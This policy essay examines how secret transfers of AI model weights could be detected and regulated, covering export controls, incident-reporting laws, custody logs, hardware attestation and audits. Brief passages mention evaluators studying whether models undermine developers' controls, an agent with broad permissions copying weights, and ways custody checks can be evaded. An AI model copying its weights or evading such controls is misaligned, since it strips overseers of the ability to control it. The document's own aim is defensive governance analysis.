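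A release can be spoken, written or visual. An engineer who shows training code to a foreign colleague on a shared screen may therefore export it without sending a file. The engineer could show a password this way in a moment, but not a large model's weights, because showing a trillion numbers at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years.

The rules cover passwords too. BIS's *Part 772* defines "access information" as information that lets someone read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as a decryption key, network access code or password. Passing on a password requires a licence if sending the weights would require one and the person passing it on knows that doing so will release the weights without the required licence.

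Sending encrypted weights may not count as an export. BIS exempts unclassified files that have strong end-to-end encryption, as long as nobody intentionally stores them in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Someone could lawfully upload encrypted weights to a server in Singapore, then break the law months later by reading the key to a buyer over the phone.

Under BIS's definition, a person has "knowledge" if they are aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided the facts. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, summarizes the test as "What did you really think was happening?" Suppose an engineer knows that a former colleague abroad has an encrypted backup of a model, and the colleague asks for the password "to check something".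 The engineer can't avoid liability just by not asking what the colleague wants to check.

| Act | Does BIS regulate it? |
|---|---|
| Emailing weights abroad or carrying them there on a drive | Yes, as an export |
| Giving a copy to a foreign colleague in California | Yes, if weights count as technology |
| Giving a copy to a US citizen in California | No |
| Storing properly encrypted weights in Singapore | No |
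| Telling someone abroad the decryption key | Yes, if the speaker knows what it will release |
| Passing American weights from one firm to another within a foreign country | Yes, as an "in-country transfer" |
| Letting someone abroad send prompts to the model | Disputed |

A US company can therefore secretly give its model to another US company without exporting anything, as long as no foreign person gets a copy. But if a foreign state steals American weights and hands them to a local firm, the rules cover both the theft and the handover, at least in principle.

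An export needs a licence only if BIS has restricted the item, the destination, the recipient or the intended use.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the US list of controlled items. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the amount DeepSeek reported for V3. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule required a licence to send these weights to any user in any country, with some exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved users.

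The control also applied to weights produced abroad in a data centre that used chips subject to US controls. It still covered a model after fine-tuning or compression. An investigator who matched a suspect model to a controlled original would therefore have had a clear legal reason to ask how its holder got the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it had told officials not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had only announced a plan to rescind it, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is not quite right to say that BIS rescinded the rule at this point. The GAO also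 concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is somewhat unclear whether anyone who exported controlled weights without a licence in the previous 18 months could still be prosecuted. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, pointed out in May that the government has five years to pursue export violations. But a prosecution seems unlikely, since any defendant could point to the government's public promise not to enforce the rule.

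Without 4E091, the US list has no entry written for model weights, but exporters may still need a licence because of who will receive them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes that BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so a US developer would need a licence to transfer its weights to Zhipu. The same transfer to an unlisted Chinese competitor might not need one.

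The rescission also reopens the question of how export rules should classify weights. The "E" in 4E091 marked them as technology. A court could instead see them as closer to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and BIS doesn't treat sharing object code with a foreign person inside the United States as a deemed export. On that view, export rules would allow someone to hand the file to a foreign engineer in California, and would apply only if somebody then took or sent it abroad.

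### The letter of 12 June 2026

BIS can also control a product without adding it to the public list, by telling one company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters are confidential, so an outside investigator might not know that a transfer required a licence.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected users. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States.

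Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a US company told officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

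Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. This is understandable, because an ordinary account doesn't show its holder's immigration status, and a company's account may serve employees of many nationalities. Anthropic's other models remained available.

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a BIS regulation, section 744.22, that lets the bureau require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the restriction applied to every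 foreign person, and the firm knows of no precedent for using section 744.22 that broadly.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 now needed a licence, even for deemed exports.

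### Whether access is an export

The letter treated use of a hosted model as a release of the model itself. Harvard Law Review predicted that the government would defend this by pointing to distillation. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce most of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, access might be nearly as good as having the weights.

According to a Harvard Law Review essay, this reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's own rules. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The essay also compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is possible but laborious. BIS still doesn't count sharing object code as a deemed export.

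The comparison with object code helps only with users inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, it matters more that the model never leaves the server. BIS gave similar advice about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the BIS website in June 2026.

The essay is much less convincing when it suggests that the rules might not cover Fable because it was widely disseminated software. Many customers had used the model, but none had received a copy.

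Distillation is a real concern, but it justifies controlling bulk extraction better than it justifies requiring a licence for a single question. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead treating an individual answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The user does receive the answer, so this avoids the argument over what counts as a release. But the June letter controlled the models themselves and didn't identify any such items.

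Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The directive's withdrawal a week later probably left the court little to decide, and no court appears to have ruled on the government's theory.

The answer affects which lent and resold credentials count as exports. If the objections are right, as seems more likely, lending an ordinary customer's key to someone abroad isn't an export, because the key doesn't give access to the weights. Lending an engineer's permission to read the weights file would still be covered. On the government's reading, a transfer station that gave Chinese customers access to a controlled model could be making an unlicensed export with every request.

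### Remote access and distillation since June

Congress could settle the question of remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its control. BIS had called for the bill to pass, but it was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

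BIS acted without the bill, but only on chips. Its November rule, which also rescinded 4E091, restricts supplying advanced chips to data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously said its rules didn't cover providing computing power, so somebody may challenge this rule too.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The 2-terabyte model in earlier examples fits on 32, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips to run 23 copies of it without reaching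 the limit. The rule may make it harder to train large models in secret, but it will do very little to stop someone running a stolen one.

The government's response to distillation has been mostly advice and diplomacy. In its April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the State Department told diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent Beijing a formal complaint. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

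The NSA, CISA and FBI have since published some of the promised advice in their joint advisory, but there is less public sign of penalties. Just Security recommends that BIS first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, with financial sanctions to follow if they continue. This would avoid having to prove in court that distillation is theft, since it isn't clear that a model's answers count as trade secrets. Charges of unauthorised computer access might fit better, because the companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts, but US prosecutors would struggle to get defendants out of China.

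A listing wouldn't recover what a company had already taken, and it can be easy to evade. Just Security cites research showing that Chinese technology companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing.

### European and Chinese transfer rules

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 also covers transfers that leave no paper. An export includes sending controlled software or technology out of the EU electronically, making it available electronically to someone outside the EU, or describing the technology over the telephone. A French company could export controlled weights by giving someone in Brazil a login to the server that holds them. But the EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export, so giving a copy to a Brazilian colleague in Paris usually wouldn't count as an export.

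The EU's list of controlled items does not appear to include model weights. A licence would usually be needed only under the clauses for unlisted items, which mainly cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers moving controlled items abroad and supplying them to foreign people or organisations, much like the American rules. China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that companies can't export without permission. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The catalogue describes technologies in general terms, so it might cover the weights of some models but not others.

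Both sets of Chinese rules cover technology leaving Chinese control. A Chinese laboratory that secretly received American weights wouldn't break these rules by accepting the file, but might by later passing a modified version to a foreign partner.

### Who has to report a theft

Some newer AI laws require developers to report security incidents to the authorities, which could expose a theft even if the developer wants to keep it quiet. None of the three sets of rules here clearly requires a report if the owner agreed to the transfer.

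| Rules | Reportable event involving weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration, if this results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A serious security breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days for a first report |

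California's condition that someone be hurt is a serious weakness. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and used it quietly for years, the developer might never have to report the theft. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview wouldn't have triggered the reporting duty either, because they reportedly reached the model but not its weights, and nobody was hurt.

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in 2025. It covered theft, accidental release and unauthorised access to weights if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if that harm hadn't yet happened. The amended act appears to have replaced this with California's approach.

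The EU code is the most useful of the three for detecting theft, because developers that sign it have to report exfiltration even if no one has been hurt. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed. Those that haven't signed have more room to argue about which incidents are serious.

All three depend on the developer discovering the theft, and all apply to things done without permission. If a chief executive approves the copy, nobody has gained unauthorised access. SB 53 might still apply indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. An executive who gave the model away might break a promise in that framework, such as a rule that the board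 must approve every external copy. But a developer whose framework made no such promise could probably hand over its weights without violating SB 53 or having to report the transfer under it.

### Weights that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights takes them outside most of these controls. US export rules don't apply to published information and software, and BIS limited its January 2025 control to "closed-weight" models. The EU's list also excludes most software and technology in the public domain. An American developer could therefore need a licence to give its weights to a company on the Entity List, but not to publish them.

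An investigator should check whether the weights were already public on the date of the suspected transfer. A leak complicates this question, because BIS generally treats material as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, anyone could download it, but Meta's licence still restricted its use and distribution.

A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further has new weights that nobody has published. Sending those weights abroad could require a licence, even though the original model was freely available to everyone.

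## Record-keeping rules that would expose a hidden transfer

Trade-secret and export cases require proof that a transfer happened. A record-keeping rule can be enforced with much less evidence. If a developer has to register every copy of a model's weights, an unregistered copy is a violation even if nobody can show where it was going. Similarly, US law requires Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign bank accounts to report them, and failing to do so is a violation whether or not they owe any tax.

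Such a rule also makes a missing record stronger evidence of a secret transfer. Suppose 90% of firms that secretly gave away a model have a gap in their storage records, but so do 60% of innocent firms, because nobody requires complete records. The gap is then weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If a rule reduced the share of innocent firms with gaps to 2%, the ratio would be 45.

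### An inventory of copies

The inventory can identify each file by its cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum. Identical copies have the same hash, so each copy also needs a serial number and a record of its location, purpose and the person responsible for it. A compressed or retrained model gets a new hash, so the developer should record the original's hash beside it. Otherwise someone could alter one weight and claim the file was a different model.

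The rule needs a practical definition of a copy. A training run that saves its progress every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 files, and a popular model may be in the memory of thousands of servers. A reasonable rule would assign serial numbers only to stored files and require a log entry each time a server loads one.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring records that would expose a hidden transfer. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's parameters. Signatories must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage. The European Commission describes the code's security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and signing the code is voluntary. Because the registry is internal, leaders who left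 a copy off it might never have to explain the omission.

An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the inventory with records kept for other purposes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to check a developer's list of models against its training logs and deployment systems. This should reveal an unlisted model, but not necessarily a second copy of a listed one. RAND's catalogue of controls recommends a central inventory of models in production, but that inventory could also leave out backups and research versions.

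### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A custody log records who held, copied or opened a set of weights, and when. To make changes detectable, the logging software can compute a hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

h₅ = H(entry 5, h₄)

If someone edits entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate them all. The developer therefore needs to send the latest hash to someone outside the firm, perhaps once a day. At 32 bytes each, a year's hashes take up less than 12 kilobytes. The outside holder can't read the log from them, but can later tell whether anyone has changed an entry made before a given hash was sent.

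Web browsers already rely on a similar system. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required new website security certificates to appear in public, tamper-evident logs, so a certificate issued in secret is of little use. For model weights, logs held by outside parties seem to be only a proposal.

The developer can also make it hard to leave an event out of the log by encrypting every stored copy and having the software that releases the decryption keys add an entry for each release.

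### Approvals, credentials and hardware

A rule that two people must approve each copy works better if neither of them has the whole key. Suppose the key is 1011. The system generates a random number, 0110, and gives it to one approver. It gives the other approver 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Each approver's number looks random by itself, but comparing the two in the same way gives the key, 1011. A real key would have 256 bits.

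Under a rule like Anthropic's, leaders could presumably tell both approvers to allow a transfer, but requiring an outside approver would make this much harder. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, similarly requires at least three of seven volunteers from outside its staff to help unlock the key that secures the top of that system. No AI developer appears to have given an outsider a veto over copies of its weights.

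Credentials that let people read the weights should expire quickly and work on only one device. The device creates a secret key inside a security chip and uses it to sign each request, so a password read out over the telephone won't work on another device. If each credential lasts an hour, a borrower who uses the access continuously for 30 days leaves 720 renewals in the log. Companies widely use credentials like these for staff and cloud accounts, but few AI developers have published how they protect weights with them. A lender who keeps the device can still use it to follow the borrower's instructions.

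The most ambitious design ties the weights to approved hardware, in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip.
2. When a server wants to load the model, its chips sign a statement of what they are and what software they are running.
3. The key service checks that statement against a list of approved machines and programs.
4. If everything matches, it sends a decryption key that only those chips can use, and the weights stay in protected memory.

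Chip makers sell hardware that can do this, and RAND's catalogue recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it protects every copy this way. The protection is also weaker against an attacker who has the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted signing keys from protected Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost under $1,000, far less than a state that had seized a data centre could spend. They showed that this could undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips too.

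### Six copies and seven decryptions

Suppose a lab declares six stored copies of a model. It says that it opened each of them once in the past three months, for a routine check, and not otherwise. An auditor finds seven decryption events in the log:

| Event | Copy opened | Machine that received the key | Approved by | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Copies 1 to 4 | Registered servers | Two storage engineers | Routine check |
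| 5 and 6 | Copies 5 and 6 | Registered backup servers | Two storage engineers | Routine check |
| 7 | Copy 6 again | A machine that isn't in the inventory | Head of infrastructure and chief operating officer | Recovery test |

The auditor first compares the log with the hashes held outside, to check that nobody has edited it. The extra event doesn't prove that there is a seventh copy, because a server that crashes while loading a model may have to request the key again. But the key went to an unregistered machine, so the auditor asks to see that machine, looks for signs of a recovery test, and interviews the two approvers separately.

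If both approvers deny approving anything, someone may have stolen their credentials. If one says that the other asked for a quick signature and gave no details, the auditor may be dealing with an insider. If both tell the same story but the machine has disappeared, the leaders come under suspicion. Under a government order, they might refuse to answer at all. Someone may also have forgotten to register a real test, which would still break the rule but would deserve a small fine rather than a criminal inquiry.

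Counting decryptions doesn't always reveal the number of copies. Once a machine has decrypted the weights, someone with enough control over it could save any number of unencrypted copies without requesting the key again. The hardware design is meant to prevent this, so a decryption log is much more informative when used with that hardware.

### Copies that predate the register

Now suppose an engineer had saved the unencrypted weights to a drive in March, and registration began in July. The lab declares six copies, the auditor finds six decryptions, and every record matches. The seventh copy doesn't appear in the log because using it doesn't require a key, and if the engineer told no one about it, the lab left it out of the declaration honestly.

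Re-encrypting all the registered copies with new keys would help only if the earlier, stolen copy was also encrypted. The lab could then destroy the old key, and that copy would be useless unless someone had also taken the key. For an unencrypted copy, the lab can search its old storage logs and ask staff to sign declarations, but a careful person who is willing to lie would evade both.

This weakness should shrink with time. A developer can register a new model from the first file its training run saves, so there is no earlier period when someone could make an unregistered copy. A regulator could therefore treat a clean register as good evidence for models trained after the rule began, but very little evidence for older ones.

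| Design | Status in late 2026 | Which givers it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory with hashes | The EU code calls for an internal registry | Careless insiders; leaders can leave a copy out |
| Tamper-evident log | In use for website certificates, proposed for weights | Outside thieves and insiders who alter records |
| Outside holder of the log's hashes | Proposed | Leaders who alter records later; a state, if the holder is beyond its reach |
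| Two-person approval | In use at Anthropic; an outside approver is only proposed | Insiders acting alone; leaders, if one approver is an outsider |
| Short-lived credentials tied to a device | Common for ordinary accounts; little is public about weights | Thieves with a copied credential; some insiders who lend theirs |
| Weights that decrypt only on approved hardware | On sale, but apparently not in use for every copy anywhere | Thieves and insiders; leaders, if an outsider controls the approved list |

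### Auditors under Illinois law

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the only US AI law that requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for ensuring compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

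The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act. An auditor could therefore probably see a custody log if the developer had promised to keep one. According to BillTrack50's summary, the act requires each developer to publish a safety framework that covers cybersecurity and internal governance, but a framework can cover both without mentioning individual copies of the model weights.

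A yearly audit leaves the developer time to rewrite a log, unless the auditor receives hashes of it between visits. If the auditor finds an unexplained copy of the weights, the details might not reach the state, because DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. This helps an investigator with a court order, but it leaves the evidence with the firm under suspicion.

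### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. A custody log needn't contain any of these, so the restrictions wouldn't stop METR from holding one.

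METR would also be free to publish what it found. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly, but can't veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Accenture, which Anthropic pays for its evaluation work, also runs a joint business group with the company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. With that much business at stake, Accenture would be a poor choice to hold evidence against Anthropic's leaders.

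OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and also plans to test its monitoring.
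- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four firms may see saved versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the project. None of the published assignments appears to include checking who holds copies of the weights.

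The rules on talking to staff matter even more for exposing a hidden transfer. OpenAI pre-approves the employees whom Apollo can interview. If any other employee contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something (Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). An engineer who knew about a secret copy would have good reason to go to a lawyer or a regulator instead.

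These are pilots, and OpenAI says it expects to deepen them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Its priorities are monitoring AI agents inside the company, controlling what those agents can do, and model alignment. Custody of the weights would fit well alongside controlling agents, since an agent with broad permissions could also copy the weights.

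### A public body

A public body would be the best single holder of a log meant to catch a firm's leaders, because a developer can't dismiss a regulator the way it can let an evaluator's contract expire. But a public body would be a bad choice for catching its own government, which might order the agency to keep quiet about a transfer or alter its records.

Earlier proposals for government registers covered models, not individual copies of them. Anthropic (2023) suggested that developers register details such as a model's specifications, computing infrastructure and safety plans with their home government before training. Illinois will collect even less relevant information. From 2027, developers must file a statement giving their identity, addresses, ownership structure and contacts, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. If the same penalty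 applied to an unregistered copy, it would cost the developer $365,000 a year, which the largest AI companies could easily afford.

The European Commission has more power, because the AI Act lets it request information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse. But it doesn't receive a running log of copies, so it has to know what to ask for.

The simplest solution would be to give the daily hashes to several holders, such as an auditor, the developer's cloud provider and public agencies in two countries. This would cost almost nothing, and anyone who wanted to rewrite the log unnoticed would have to corrupt every holder. The full log could stay with the developer until an auditor or a court needed it. If the developer claimed to have lost it, the hashes would at least prove that it had existed.

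### What the records would cost

If researchers make 20 requests a day and each waits two hours for a second approver, the delays total 40 hours a day. The lab could avoid most of this by automatically approving copies between registered machines and requiring human approval only for copies sent elsewhere. An outside approver would also have to be available at night, in case the lab had to restore a model after a failure.

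A full custody log would be valuable to a thief because it shows where every copy is and whom to bribe. The people who inspect it are also a risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working at two labs at once, which seems reasonable, and having company employees watch them work. Having employees watch would discourage anyone at the company who wanted to tell the evaluators about a hidden copy, because a colleague would be in the room.

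Because the log also records when named people work and what they open, staff may fear that the company will use it to find out who has been talking to outsiders. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. A custody rule doesn't need anything from personal phones, and it could replace names in the log with code numbers, which the auditor would match to people only when an entry needed explaining.

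State secrecy is harder to accommodate. A government that runs a model on a classified network won't tell a private auditor where the machines are, but exempting it completely would make the network a good place to hide copies. The developer could register a sealed entry, which is a hash of the details combined with a long random number so that nobody can guess them. Outsiders could then see, for example, that three classified copies were registered, and an inspector with clearance could check that there wasn't a fourth. This would help a government control its contractors, but it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to hide a copy from everyone.

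### Amnesty for late disclosure

An amnesty could help with copies that predate the register. Anyone who declared an old copy by a deadline would avoid the penalty for not having recorded it, provided they named everyone who had received it. The owner and the authorities would then know who had the weights, although the declaration wouldn't bring them back.

People take amnesty offers when they expect to be caught. Suppose a firm faces a $100 million fine and sees a 5% chance of discovery, so its expected fine is $5 million. If disclosure would cost it $20 million in lost business, it will probably stay silent. At a 30% chance, the expected fine is $30 million, and disclosing is cheaper. The US tax authority's amnesty for hidden foreign accounts attracted more than 56,000 taxpayers between 2009 and 2018 and collected $11.1 billion. It began as the Swiss bank UBS was handing over customers'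 names, which made discovery much more likely. Someone who holds a secret copy of a model does not yet face a comparable risk of discovery.

The authorities could increase the pressure to confess by offering full protection only to the first participant who comes forward, as US antitrust officials do with price-fixing cartels. At least two parties know about most handovers, so each would have to worry that the other would confess first.

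An amnesty could encourage people to make copies while they can still be forgiven. The government can largely prevent this by covering only copies made before it announced the scheme, though it would need evidence of when each copy was made. An amnesty is also unfair to owners of stolen weights. It could leave them free to sue, but then fewer thieves would come forward. An amnesty seems best suited to firms that made undocumented copies willingly or carelessly, and least useful against a foreign state, which has little reason to fear the fine.

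### Presuming the worst of missing records

A law could also presume that an unexplained gap in the custody log hides a transfer, and require the developer to prove otherwise. US employment law has a milder version. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that when an employer fails to keep the required records of working hours, workers can estimate their unpaid hours from reasonable evidence, and the employer must then rebut the estimate. Otherwise the employer would benefit from its own failure to keep records.

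The comparison supports a limited presumption. The workers still had to show that they had done unpaid work, so a regulator should need evidence beyond the gap in the records, such as a matching model or a key sent to an unregistered machine. Otherwise, the rule would treat a disorganised start-up like a firm that gave away its model.

A more troubling objection is that an intruder who steals the weights may also delete the log, leaving the victim to prove that it didn't give away its own model. Hashes stored outside the company would show roughly when somebody altered the records, and the law could suspend the presumption for a developer that promptly reported a break-in. Dishonest leaders might stage a break-in to qualify for this exception, so investigators would still have to check whether it was real.

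The presumption could also encourage firms to forge records instead of leaving gaps. Daily hashes make it difficult to forge an old entry, but they don't stop a firm from writing a false one on the day. The presumption could support a fine or the loss of a licence, but it would be of little use in a US criminal trial. Prosecutors would still have to prove the transfer, because the Constitution doesn't allow a court to make the defendant disprove an element of the crime.
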